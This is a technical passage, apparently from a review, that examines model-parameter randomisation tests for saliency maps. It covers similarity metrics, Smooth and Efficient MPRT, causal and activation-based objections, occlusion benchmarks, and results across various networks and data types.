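A two-colour display helps but may not be enough, because the outline of the digit stayed prominent in the label test even with two colours. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the effect on viewers needs more study. Changing the display cannot fix Guided Backpropagation, because randomising the last layer leaves its raw scores almost unchanged.

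### Why noise gets the best score

Absolute values made a sensitive method look insensitive. The measures can also err in the other direction and reward a map for containing noise.

Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. They consider windows with fixed means and a covariance that is zero or positive. The absolute value of the expected SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

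C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The bound follows from the formula. The first factor cannot exceed 1, because 2|μ_A μ_B| never exceeds μ_A² + μ_B². The second factor grows with the covariance and equals the expression above when the covariance is zero. If both windows have a variance of 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0036, the bound is 0.043. Pure noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it gets a nearly perfect score in the parameter test even though it contains no information about the network.

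The bound is low only where the scores vary a lot compared with C₂. In a faint region where both variances are 0.0004, it is 0.82. Two unrelated maps can therefore have a high SSIM if each has a few strong pixels on a nearly empty background. This may partly explain why Adebayo and colleagues found high SSIM values for Integrated Gradients when the signed correlation was zero.

Spearman correlation has the same weakness as SSIM, since unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between maps, which requires a common scale. Dividing by the largest score would let a single extreme pixel shrink all the others, so they divide by the root mean square, which makes each map's average squared score 1. They don't subtract the mean first because a score of zero stands for "no contribution". With this scaling, unrelated maps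 with means near zero have a mean squared difference of about 2, the maximum if negative covariance is excluded. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. They see this as a possible sign of noise, but correct maps of two unrelated functions could also differ by 2.

The gradient map is especially hard to judge because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. The map is still accurate, since it gives the exact slopes at that input. But its low similarity after randomisation has two sources, the change of weights and the roughness of the gradient, and the similarity score doesn't separate them.

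Adding noise to a method's maps can make it look much better in the randomisation test while making it less informative. Suppose a method draws the same outline for every network, and the scores in this outline have a variance of 1. Its maps before and after randomisation have a Pearson correlation of 1. If the method then adds independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

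Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can be used to judge whether randomisation affects a map, but not to rank the methods that pass. A correlation of 0.1 rather than 0.3 is no evidence that a method is better. Five of the six helped to introduce LRP and so, like Sundararajan and Taly, had a stake in the outcome, but readers can check their theorem in a few lines.

Even the yes-or-no judgement needs a control if the method involves chance. The noisy outline above changes between runs on the same network, so a change after randomisation does not show that the map depends on the weights. The experimenter has to run the method twice on the trained network and show that randomising the weights changes the map more than repeating the run does. Trędowicz and colleagues made this comparison for SEAMS in 2026. A deterministic method does not need this control, because any change in its raw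 scores must come from the weights.

### Smooth MPRT

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the parameter test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT. They had presented early versions of two repairs at a workshop in 2023, in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT removes some of the noise before comparing the maps:

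1. Make N copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Randomise part of the network and do the same with the same copies.
4. Compare the two averages by SSIM, then randomise the next layer and repeat.

Hedström and colleagues tried values of N from 1 to 300 and recommend 50, because results changed little above that. They tested seven methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. As Binder and colleagues would predict, averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient-based maps considerably but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or the z-plus rule.

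However, averaging narrowed the gap between the methods only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap; otherwise, averaging is an incomplete fix.

Averaging also changes the method under test. It turns the gradient into SmoothGrad, so an engineer can't use Smooth MPRT to learn how the plain gradient behaves, and Hedström and colleagues concede that it blurs the distinction between such methods. They add that noisiness may be a genuine property of a method, and that a user will see the noisy map, not the averaged one. Averaging also doesn't catch every useless map. For instance, the random number generator seeded with the network's weights produces the same map for all 50 copies, so the average is just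 as random.

Unlike the original test, Hedström and colleagues' experiments randomised the layers from the image upwards because, as Binder and colleagues argue, randomising from the top preserves the strong activations of the early layers and so limits how much even a faithful map should change. In a separate comparison of the two orders, Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule seemed almost unaffected when randomisation began at the top, but changed more when it began at the bottom. This fits the evidence that both methods depend on the early layers, but it does not show that they use the last layers. Starting from the bottom also makes it harder to see when a method ignores the last layers.

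### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It compares their entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over their range:

1. Compute a map with the trained network, divide the range of its scores into B equal bins, and find the share pᵢ of the scores in each bin.
2. Compute the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
3. Randomise the whole network and compute the entropy ξ′ of the new map in the same way.
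4. Report the relative increase, q = (ξ′ − ξ)/ξ.

Suppose eight pixels are sorted into four bins (Hedström and colleagues used 100), and the trained network's map puts 6, 1, 1 and 0 pixels in them. With natural logarithms, its entropy is 0.74. If the random network's map puts two pixels in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and q is 0.88. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to have a positive q, because a random network is less certain of its predictions and its map should be less informative.

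They applied the test to ten methods and to uniformly random maps. The models were VGG-16 and ResNet-18, tested on photographs, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, tested on digits and clothing. No method was consistently best. The ranking often differed sharply from that of the ordinary parameter test, and Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random maps ranked lower than in the ordinary test, which was one purpose of the change, but in some settings the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins. A uniformly random map has almost the same entropy every time, so its q should be close to zero. Methods that ranked below the random maps probably produced maps whose entropy fell after randomisation.

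The expectation behind the test is questionable. A linear model with 100 trained weights evenly spaced from 1 to 100 has a gradient map that puts one score in each bin, which gives the highest possible entropy. Random weights from a normal distribution cluster near the middle of their range, so the entropy falls and q is negative. The gradient map therefore gets a bad score even though it is exactly right for both models.

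Entropy also ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moves the same scores to different pixels, q is zero even though the map has changed. The same happens with the three-feature maps from the beginning of this section. Each has three scores in three different bins, so both have an entropy of log 3 and q is zero, although their signed correlation is −1. A q of zero therefore doesn't show whether the map depends on the weights, although a nonzero q shows that it does if the method has no randomness.

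Hedström and colleagues mention other weaknesses, including the choice of the number of bins and a possible influence of object size. They also tested the reliability of all three tests by disturbing the images and the networks' weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a small disturbance and different ones after a large one. Perfect reliability would be 1. They measured it for four groups of saliency methods in each setting, and averaging over the groups gives:

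| Network and images | Efficient MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Ordinary MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, clothing | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| LeNet, digits | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.572 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.645 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.602 |

The ordinary test never came first in the 16 combinations of setting and group, but it beat one of its two replacements in eight of them. Efficient MPRT's lead comes mainly from the small networks, and on photographs the three tests are within 0.02 of each other. Many of the individual scores have standard deviations of around 0.05, so these differences are too small to settle which test to use on large networks. A test can also raise its reliability score by behaving consistently under disturbance, even if it doesn't measure whether a map is right.

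When Hedström and colleagues randomised the networks, the maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so they count all ten as passing the yes-or-no test. For Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule, this result doesn't show whether the maps depend on the last layers, because the early layers were random too and could have caused the change.

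## When a faithful map should survive randomisation

A parameter randomisation test is informative about a saliency method only if the correct map for the randomised network differs from the correct map for the trained one. If both networks respond to the same pixels, a faithful method will mark those pixels both times and seem to have failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this can happen because of the images researchers use, while Binder and colleagues argue that it can happen because randomisation leaves much of the network's behaviour in place.

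### One object in the middle of the picture

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A network that has learned to recognise digits has to rely on the strokes. The black pixels have a value of zero, so they contribute nothing to a random network's output either. Yona and Greenfeld point out that the maps for both networks could correctly mark the digit, in which case we could learn nothing about the method from their similarity. They suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where a photograph typically shows a single object near the centre.

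There is some evidence that random networks do pick out objects. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, kept the positions with above-average totals and used them to predict a box around the object. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the annotated box was at least half of the area the two covered together. They also tried class activation mapping (CAM), which weights each feature map by the last layer's weight for the class:

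| Network and method | Correct, trained | Correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sum of feature maps | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| ViT-Base (a transformer), sum of features | 50.9% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 52.9% | 33.8% |

A box around the whole image would be correct for 38.8% of the photographs. The random ResNet-50 beats that and comes close to the trained one. Cao and Wu suspect that smooth backgrounds are more likely than textured objects to end up as zeros after many ReLUs. When they replaced the ReLUs with arctangent functions, the random network's accuracy fell to 36.6%. The effect also depends on the architecture. A random VGG-16, the network used in many of the randomisation tests, reached only 40.8%.

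The CAM result limits the objection. CAM uses the same feature maps, but when its last layer has random weights, it does worse than a box around the whole image. So a random network's strongest activations can lie on the object while a map for one of its logits misses it.

Some random networks don't respond to the object at all. *Playing the Network Backward* found that covering parts of the image no longer changed the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate contributions by covering patches, gave constant maps for that network. A map that still marked the object would have misrepresented the object's contribution to the output.

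### The causal argument

Yona and Greenfeld express their objection as a causal graph with four variables: the task (a distribution of images and labels), the image, the model (trained or random) and the map. Arrows run from the image and the model to the map, because the method computes the map from both. Arrows also run from the task to the model, which learns the task, and to the image, which comes from the task's data.

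This gives a second connection between model and map, which leads from the model back to the task and then through the image to the map. Such a connection is called a back-door path, and a comparison that ignores it can mistake the influence of the task for that of the model. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the trained and random networks within each task and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(T = t | X = x)

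Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image.

Yona and Greenfeld's graph doesn't quite support their description of the problem as confounding. The back-door path runs through the image, and the parameter test already blocks it by comparing maps of the same image. A simpler version of their objection is sound even without the graph. How much training changes a map depends on what the network has to learn, so an experimenter who tries only one task may have picked one where the change is small.

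### Half digits, added shapes and paired photographs

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. For an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map differed visibly from the random network's.

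The formula shows why this matters to them. If ordinary digit recognition and the new task are equally likely at the outset, an intact digit comes from ordinary recognition with probability 2/3, because the new task leaves only half of its digits intact. Yona and Greenfeld accept from the 2018 paper that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change for ordinary recognition. Λ is then a third of the difference for the new task, which is clearly not zero. (The 2018 result they rely on may itself be a product of the bug in the original code.)

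In the next experiment, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

Finally, Yona and Greenfeld joined small ImageNet pictures in pairs. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. They placed the two pictures in random positions and always used the class of the picture from the first group as the label. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 further on these pairs until its test accuracy was about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing. For an espresso next to a baboon, both methods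 then marked only the espresso. With a ResNet-18 with random weights, or the pretrained one before the extra training, both methods marked both pictures.

An edge detector could not have produced these results, so Guided Backpropagation responds to something the networks learned. But the experiments don't show that it responds to the last layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained networks with fully random ones, or with networks trained for something else, so the early layers could differ too. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn filters that let little of the baboon through, so a filtered copy of the image will show only the espresso. If so, the map would look the same if the user asked about "banana" instead.

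The evidence is also informal, since Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores. We can be less sure that the network ignores the second picture at an accuracy of 0.77 than at 0.99, and so less sure which map is correct.

They conclude that the parameter test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation. However, their version of the test is easier to pass, since a change on any one task is usually enough. They concede that this condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

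### What the unrandomised layers determine

Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)). The lower layers, φ, keep their trained weights, and the experimenter randomises the upper layers, g. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f doesn't either, whatever g is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

Suppose φ turns three pixels into two features, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and so ignores x₃. If the last layer has weights 3 and 1, the gradient is (4, 2, 0). If randomisation changes the weights to −2 and 0.5, the gradient becomes (−1.5, −2.5, 0). The third pixel correctly scores zero both times. The Spearman correlation between the two maps is 0.5 for absolute scores, partly because of this shared zero, and −0.5 for signed scores.

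Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out before and after randomisation, while a lake and some grass stayed blank. A map for the summed activations of layer 12 showed a similar pattern. This demonstration is partly circular, because it uses LRP to show what a faithful map should look like. The argument about ignored pixels doesn't depend on it, but that argument is no reason to expect the scores of other pixels to stay the same.

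### Skip connections

A ResNet retains more of its behaviour when an experimenter randomises a single layer. Each of its blocks adds the output of a few weighted layers to a copy of the block's input, which arrives through a skip connection. Binder and colleagues approximate the network as

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomised weights. A depends on these weights, but B, which includes the signal from the skip connection, does not. If a method's map for a sum is the sum of its maps, the part for B will survive. Suppose B contributes (8, 2) to the scores of two pixels and A contributes (1, −1), so that the map is (9, 1). If randomisation changes A's contribution to (−1, 1), the correct map becomes (7, 3), and the first pixel still ranks higher.

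Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34 and found that, for three photographs, its 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. When they randomised a layer in the last block, the LRP maps also stayed largely the same, and almost all of the change was in the part of the maps that had passed through the weighted layers. A faithful map should behave like this, because the output had changed little.

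The result doesn't carry over to cascading randomisation, which starts with the layer that computes the logits, because no skip connection bypasses that layer. When Hedström and colleagues applied the cascade to VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, after they randomised the first layer in the sequence. The same happened when they started from the input end of the network. VGG-16, which provided much of the evidence against Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule, also has no skip connections.

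### Why strong activations tend to stay dominant

Binder and colleagues' remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Even if the upper layers are random, the strongest activations of the last trained layer will probably contribute the most to the output.

Take a neuron with some strong inputs and some weak ones, where every strong input is at least K times as large as every weak one. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let U be the total contribution of the strong inputs and V that of the weak ones. U and V are also normal with mean zero, and the ratio of two such independent variables has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. It follows that

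P(V ≥ U, given U > 0) ≤ ½ − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of weak inputs divided by the number of strong ones. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is 0.032.

The theorem in the main text describes this as the probability of the event 0 < U ≤ V. The proof in the supplement, however, takes U > 0 as given. Since U is positive only half the time, the bound for the event itself is 0.016. If the question is which group contributes more in absolute size, whatever the signs, the bound is 0.063. All three grow when there are many weak inputs:

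| Weak inputs per strong input (K = 10) | V ≥ U, given U > 0 | 0 < U ≤ V | V larger in absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

Binder and colleagues also estimated the conditional probability from the activations of three trained networks and found it to be low. But they compared the strongest 5 to 15% of activations with the weakest 10 to 50% and left out those in between.

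The theorem supports the claim about size but not about sign, since U is as likely to be negative as positive. The condition U > 0 makes sense in a hidden layer, where a ReLU blocks neurons with negative totals, but a logit has no ReLU. After the last layer is randomised, a strong feature is as likely to count against the class as for it, and a correct map of contributions has to reflect that.

Binder and colleagues need a further property to extend the argument from activations to maps. If two inputs make positive contributions to the same neuron and have no other connections, the one that contributes more must get a score at least as large as the other's. They prove that gradient times input, the alpha-beta rule and Shapley values (a feature's average effect when features are added in random order) have this property.

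Guided Backpropagation doesn't have this property, because it passes back the weights without multiplying them by the activations. An input of 10 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 1, and an input of 1 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5. If the neuron receives a backward signal of 1, Guided Backpropagation scores the first input 0.1 and the second 0.5. The proof therefore can't justify the stability of its maps, although Binder and colleagues consider them consistent with their theory.

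Hedström and colleagues' comparison of the two orders of randomisation partly tests the theory. When they started randomising from the image end of the network, SSIM fell faster for all methods and the gaps between them narrowed, as the theory predicts. But the ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Preserved activations thus seem to explain part of the similarity but little of the ranking, unless something else, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, masked their effect.

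### The occlusion results

Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain a conflict between two kinds of test. They used three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they took the 30 square regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and measured how far the network's softmax score (its probability for the class) fell. Thirty regions of 15 by 15 pixels cover at most 13% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

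Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the parameter test with SSIM.

The gradient's poor result doesn't mean its map is wrong. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, whereas blurring a region changes many pixels at once by a large amount. Positive and negative slopes within a region can also cancel when averaged. The "different questions" defence works here because the target quantity is clear and the gradient gives it exactly.

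Guided Backpropagation's good result shows that its maps find regions the network needs, but not that they explain the class. A map that marks a photograph's only object for every class will do well here, as it would in tests of finding objects. A filtered copy of the image could be such a map. Cao and Wu's random ResNet-50 located objects almost as often as the trained one, although it had been given no labels. A fixed bias towards the middle of the picture can also help, and *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for this.

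The same conflict appears in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which reports a parameter test on a vision transformer. Two methods with strong occlusion-type scores kept a cosine similarity of almost 1 after full randomisation. One of them was RISE, which has an advantage in occlusion-type tests because it computes its maps by covering random parts of the image. The researchers interpret the occlusion-type scores cautiously. They are equally cautious about cosine similarity, which can be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The transformer's own built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, but the overlap between the top tenth of its patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give.

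### How the replacement affects occlusion scores

The result of an occlusion test also depends on what replaces the covered pixels. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined five kinds of replacement, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups. They used each to rank five attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images. Covering the highest-scoring patches first produced 17 different rankings, and covering the lowest-scoring first produced 23.

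In one comparison, Integrated Gradients ranked above LRP and the gradient when the replacements came from training images, but below both when a diffusion model (an image generator) filled the gaps. With the least reliable replacements, the random ordering beat established methods. Blücher and colleagues reduced the number of rankings to seven by combining the two orders of covering into one score, the area between their curves.

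The problem extends to Guided Backpropagation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compares twelve evaluation strategies on methods based on it and on Integrated Gradients. Replacing pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours instead of a fixed value made the rankings more consistent. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in the prediction to the unnatural images created by covering scattered pixels. A map can therefore score better by producing such images, without finding more of the evidence the network uses.

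Binder and colleagues use blurred patches, which preserve the colours of the photograph and probably reduce this problem. They acknowledge, however, that occlusion is "not a perfect criterion" and that other replacements would give different results. The conflict between the tests therefore doesn't prove that the parameter test is the one at fault.

### How far the objections reach

Both papers accept that maps should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say that nobody should use a model-independent method for debugging or explanation, and Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its maps. Their objections concern how much change to expect.

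Some similarity also comes from a method's design. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that, on VGG-16 and a vision transformer, LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after full randomisation, although their Spearman correlation was low. Both methods score superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The patch outlines depend only on the image, so randomising the model changed the scores but not the outlines.

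These arguments can explain why two maps are similar, but not why they are identical. Sixt and colleagues randomised only VGG-16's last layer, which made the logit a different function of the same features, yet Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed exactly the same. One map can be correct for both functions only if they have the same slopes or the same contributions, which there is no reason to expect from random weights. In the three-pixel example, the correct gradient stays zero at one pixel but changes at the other two.

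A defender could reply that Guided Backpropagation is meant to measure something else, such as the image content that passes through the convolutional layers. The unchanged map might then be right, but it would describe those layers rather than explain why the network chose one class over another.

Binder and colleagues also object that nobody deploys a partly random network, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. But the random network serves only to show which weights the method used in its map for the trained network. Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism but still use randomisation as one diagnostic among several.

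The random-class test leaves every trained weight in place, so it avoids the dispute about damaged networks. The point about ignored pixels still applies, since all classes share the lower layers and a pixel that these layers ignore is irrelevant to every class. Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to the average similarity over ImageNet photographs, which typically show a single object. The objection is much weaker for the photograph of a cat and a dog, where the z-plus maps for the two animals were almost identical.

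## Results on other networks and other kinds of data

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks with ReLUs that classify photographs, and the same methods can behave differently elsewhere. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease classification, SmoothGrad's maps for 40 apple images kept a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the original maps after the researchers randomised the classifier, and 0.81 after they also randomised the last feature block. The correlation fell to 0.32 only when they randomised layers further down as well. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when only the classifier was randomised. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scored 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using other criteria, and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. So whether a method passes or fails probably also depends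 on the network and the data.

### The input factor in photographs and in text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascade on an Inception network for photographs and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used the usual version of Integrated Gradients, called global, and a local version that leaves out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. On photographs, the local maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, but the global maps still showed the picture, and their SSIM was about twice as high. On text, the attributions from both versions changed, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero.

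They attribute the difference to a sum. A word enters BERT as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives each of these a score. Nobody can read the individual scores, so researchers add them up to get one score per word. Suppose two words differ from the baseline by (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the average slopes are (1, −1) for both:

| | Products, word 1 | Products, word 2 | Word scores |
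|---|---|---|---|
| Trained slopes (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 and −1 |
| Random slopes (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 and 3 |

The absolute products are the same in both rows, so the input's structure is still there before the products are added. It disappears when positive and negative products cancel. Embeddings also have less structure to pass on than photographs, where neighbouring pixels form outlines.

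The contrast between images and text is smaller than it looks, because the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. In an appendix, Kokhlikyan and colleagues report Spearman correlations for both. On photographs, the correlation dropped to about zero as soon as the last layer was random, with or without the input factor, and on text the median was also near zero. By that measure, Integrated Gradients responded to the weights in both networks, but the visible picture in the map didn't carry over to text. The text correlations varied more, as expected with short inputs. For a sentence of seven tokens, like the one they display, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41.

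### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They randomised growing shares of the weights, starting from the last layers, and computed maps for 15 images with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They then scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture had changed or the map looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score is 7:

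| Detector | Guided Backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated Gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but on Faster R-CNN the choice of method changes the result by four points.

When the weights of Faster R-CNN were random, its saliency maps showed a checkerboard artefact. The pattern moved across the image, but the similarity score (SSIM) stayed high because the squares looked alike. This makes it hard to tell from the score how much the attribution method used the weights.

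The paper is also inconsistent about which methods passed. Every method passes in the results section, Faster R-CNN fails in the figure captions, and only EfficientDet-D0 passes in the conclusion. Part of the problem is the lenient rule that meeting any one of the six criteria counts as a pass. One criterion is a change in the range of the scores, so a map that only became fainter would pass.

In a label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on images of marine debris with random labels and displaced boxes. All four methods gave different maps for this detector than for a properly trained one, although for some objects only the intensity and texture differed.

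### Guided Backpropagation without ReLUs

Guided Backpropagation's score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 is really a score for the plain gradient. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, the two methods act alike on this detector, because they differ only at ReLUs and it has none.

Some networks have ReLUs in only some of their parts. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied Guided Backpropagation to models that answer questions about pictures. The part that processes the question typically had no ReLUs, so the scores for the words were true gradients, while those for the pixels were not. Even in a network with ReLUs throughout, the Guided Backpropagation map can depend on which ReLUs use the modified rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried the rule at all ReLUs and, as a variant, only at those in the convolutional layers.

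There is more than one way to extend Guided Backpropagation's rule to other activation functions. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input z by the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its slope is negative for inputs below about −1.28. At z = −2 the slope is −0.09, so an arriving signal of 3 leaves as −0.27. A rule that blocks negative arriving signals lets this one through, but a rule that blocks negative departing signals stops it. With a ReLU the two rules agree, since its slope is never negative. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), which modifies the backward pass in a different way, has to specify a separate rule for each of ReLU, SiLU and GELU, another smooth activation function. Doing the same for Guided Backpropagation would produce a new method, and the VGG-16 results would not show whether that method ignores the last layers.

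### Model size and pretraining

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, kept the methods fixed and varied the network. They re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers and reported one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a higher score means more change. They used 32 pet photographs for each of three random seeds. These are some of the results:

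| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| ViT-L/16 (a transformer), pretrained | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.571 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 make the clearest comparison. They share an architecture and both classify the pets almost perfectly, but every method scores much higher on the pretrained version, so the scores depend on more than the method. The method still matters, since Grad-CAM scored lowest of the five methods on every network tested.

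Cedro and Chlebus infer that pretraining makes the maps depend more on the learned weights. They may be right, but rougher gradients in the pretrained network would also raise the score, and they had no control to separate the two explanations. A control would also show how high the score can go. Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 positions, and two unrelated maps of that size would typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.11. By that estimate, 0.904 is already as high as one could expect.

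The comparison between network sizes is harder to interpret because ten layers are a much larger part of ResNet-18 than of ResNet-101. This difference does, however, make it more striking that the gradient maps changed more in ResNet-101. The absolute correlation also does not distinguish a map from its sign-reversed version.

### An embedding model with one shuffled layer

Some networks represent images or captions as points in a space where similar items lie close together. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) introduced a method that marks which parts of an image bring it closer to a second item and which push it away. The method masks random parts of the image 1,000 times and ranks the masked images by their distance to the second item. The map is the difference between the masks from the nearest tenth of the ranking and those from the farthest tenth.

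They tested it on VGG-16 with a picture of a bee and one of a fly, shuffling the weights within layers. When they shuffled from the last layer down, the Spearman correlation with the original map was 0.09 after one layer and stayed between −0.27 and 0.28. Starting from the first layer gave similar results. But when they shuffled one layer at a time and left the others intact, the correlation was 0.92 for layer 4 and between 0.41 and 0.67 for nine of the other 15 layers.

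Meijer and Bos conclude that the maps depend strongly on the model, citing low correlations "after first-layer randomization" in all three modes. The correlations are low in the first row of their table, but the later rows for single layers don't support their conclusion.

Even so, 0.92 need not be a failure. Distance Explainer uses the weights only through the distances that the network produces, so it can't ignore a layer in the way that Guided Backpropagation does. The map was most likely stable because shuffling layer 4 hardly changed which covered images were close to the fly, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either. One could check this by correlating the 1,000 distances before and after the shuffle. One would also want the correlation between two runs with fresh masks on the intact network. Meijer and Bos did compare such runs, but they report the spread per pixel,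 which can't be compared with a correlation of 0.92.

### A smaller map with the same pattern

Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, trained a classifier to detect muscle-related back pain in three-dimensional ultrasound scans. To find out which tissues it relied on, they masked each of six tissues in turn, from skin to muscle, and recorded the absolute change in the logit. They then re-initialised the classifier and computed the scores again. The average fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845, and they took this as proof that the scores come from learned representations. (They describe the drop as more than 1,000-fold in the text and more than 2,400-fold in a caption. The two averages give about 1,480.)

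The average can't show whether the pattern changed. In one type of scan, the three highest scores were 0.420 for the deep fascial membrane, 0.279 for muscle and 0.209 for deep fat. If randomisation divided every score by 1,480, these would become 0.000284, 0.000189 and 0.000141. The proportions would be the same, and so would the picture after the usual rescaling for display. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation would be 1, which is the worst possible result in an ordinary parameter test. The map would still pass by the standard of Zeng and colleagues.

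The drop does reflect the classifier's behaviour, because with random weights its output barely changed when they masked a tissue. To test the pattern, they could have compared the two sets of six scores for each scan. A glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, made a similar comparison. It divided each retinal image into seven sectors, including the background, and correlated the sector scores of trained and randomised networks across 148 images. No correlation exceeded about 0.25 in absolute value.

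A randomised network can also produce maps with no pattern to compare. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) ran the randomisation cascade on driving models. For steering, the rank correlation fell to 0.44 partway through and ended at 0.56. For the other outputs, the maps became almost constant, so the paper treated the correlation as undefined. *Playing the Network Backward* assigns constant maps a similarity of 0 by convention, which makes the same outcome count as a very good result.

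### Control pairs in a weather model

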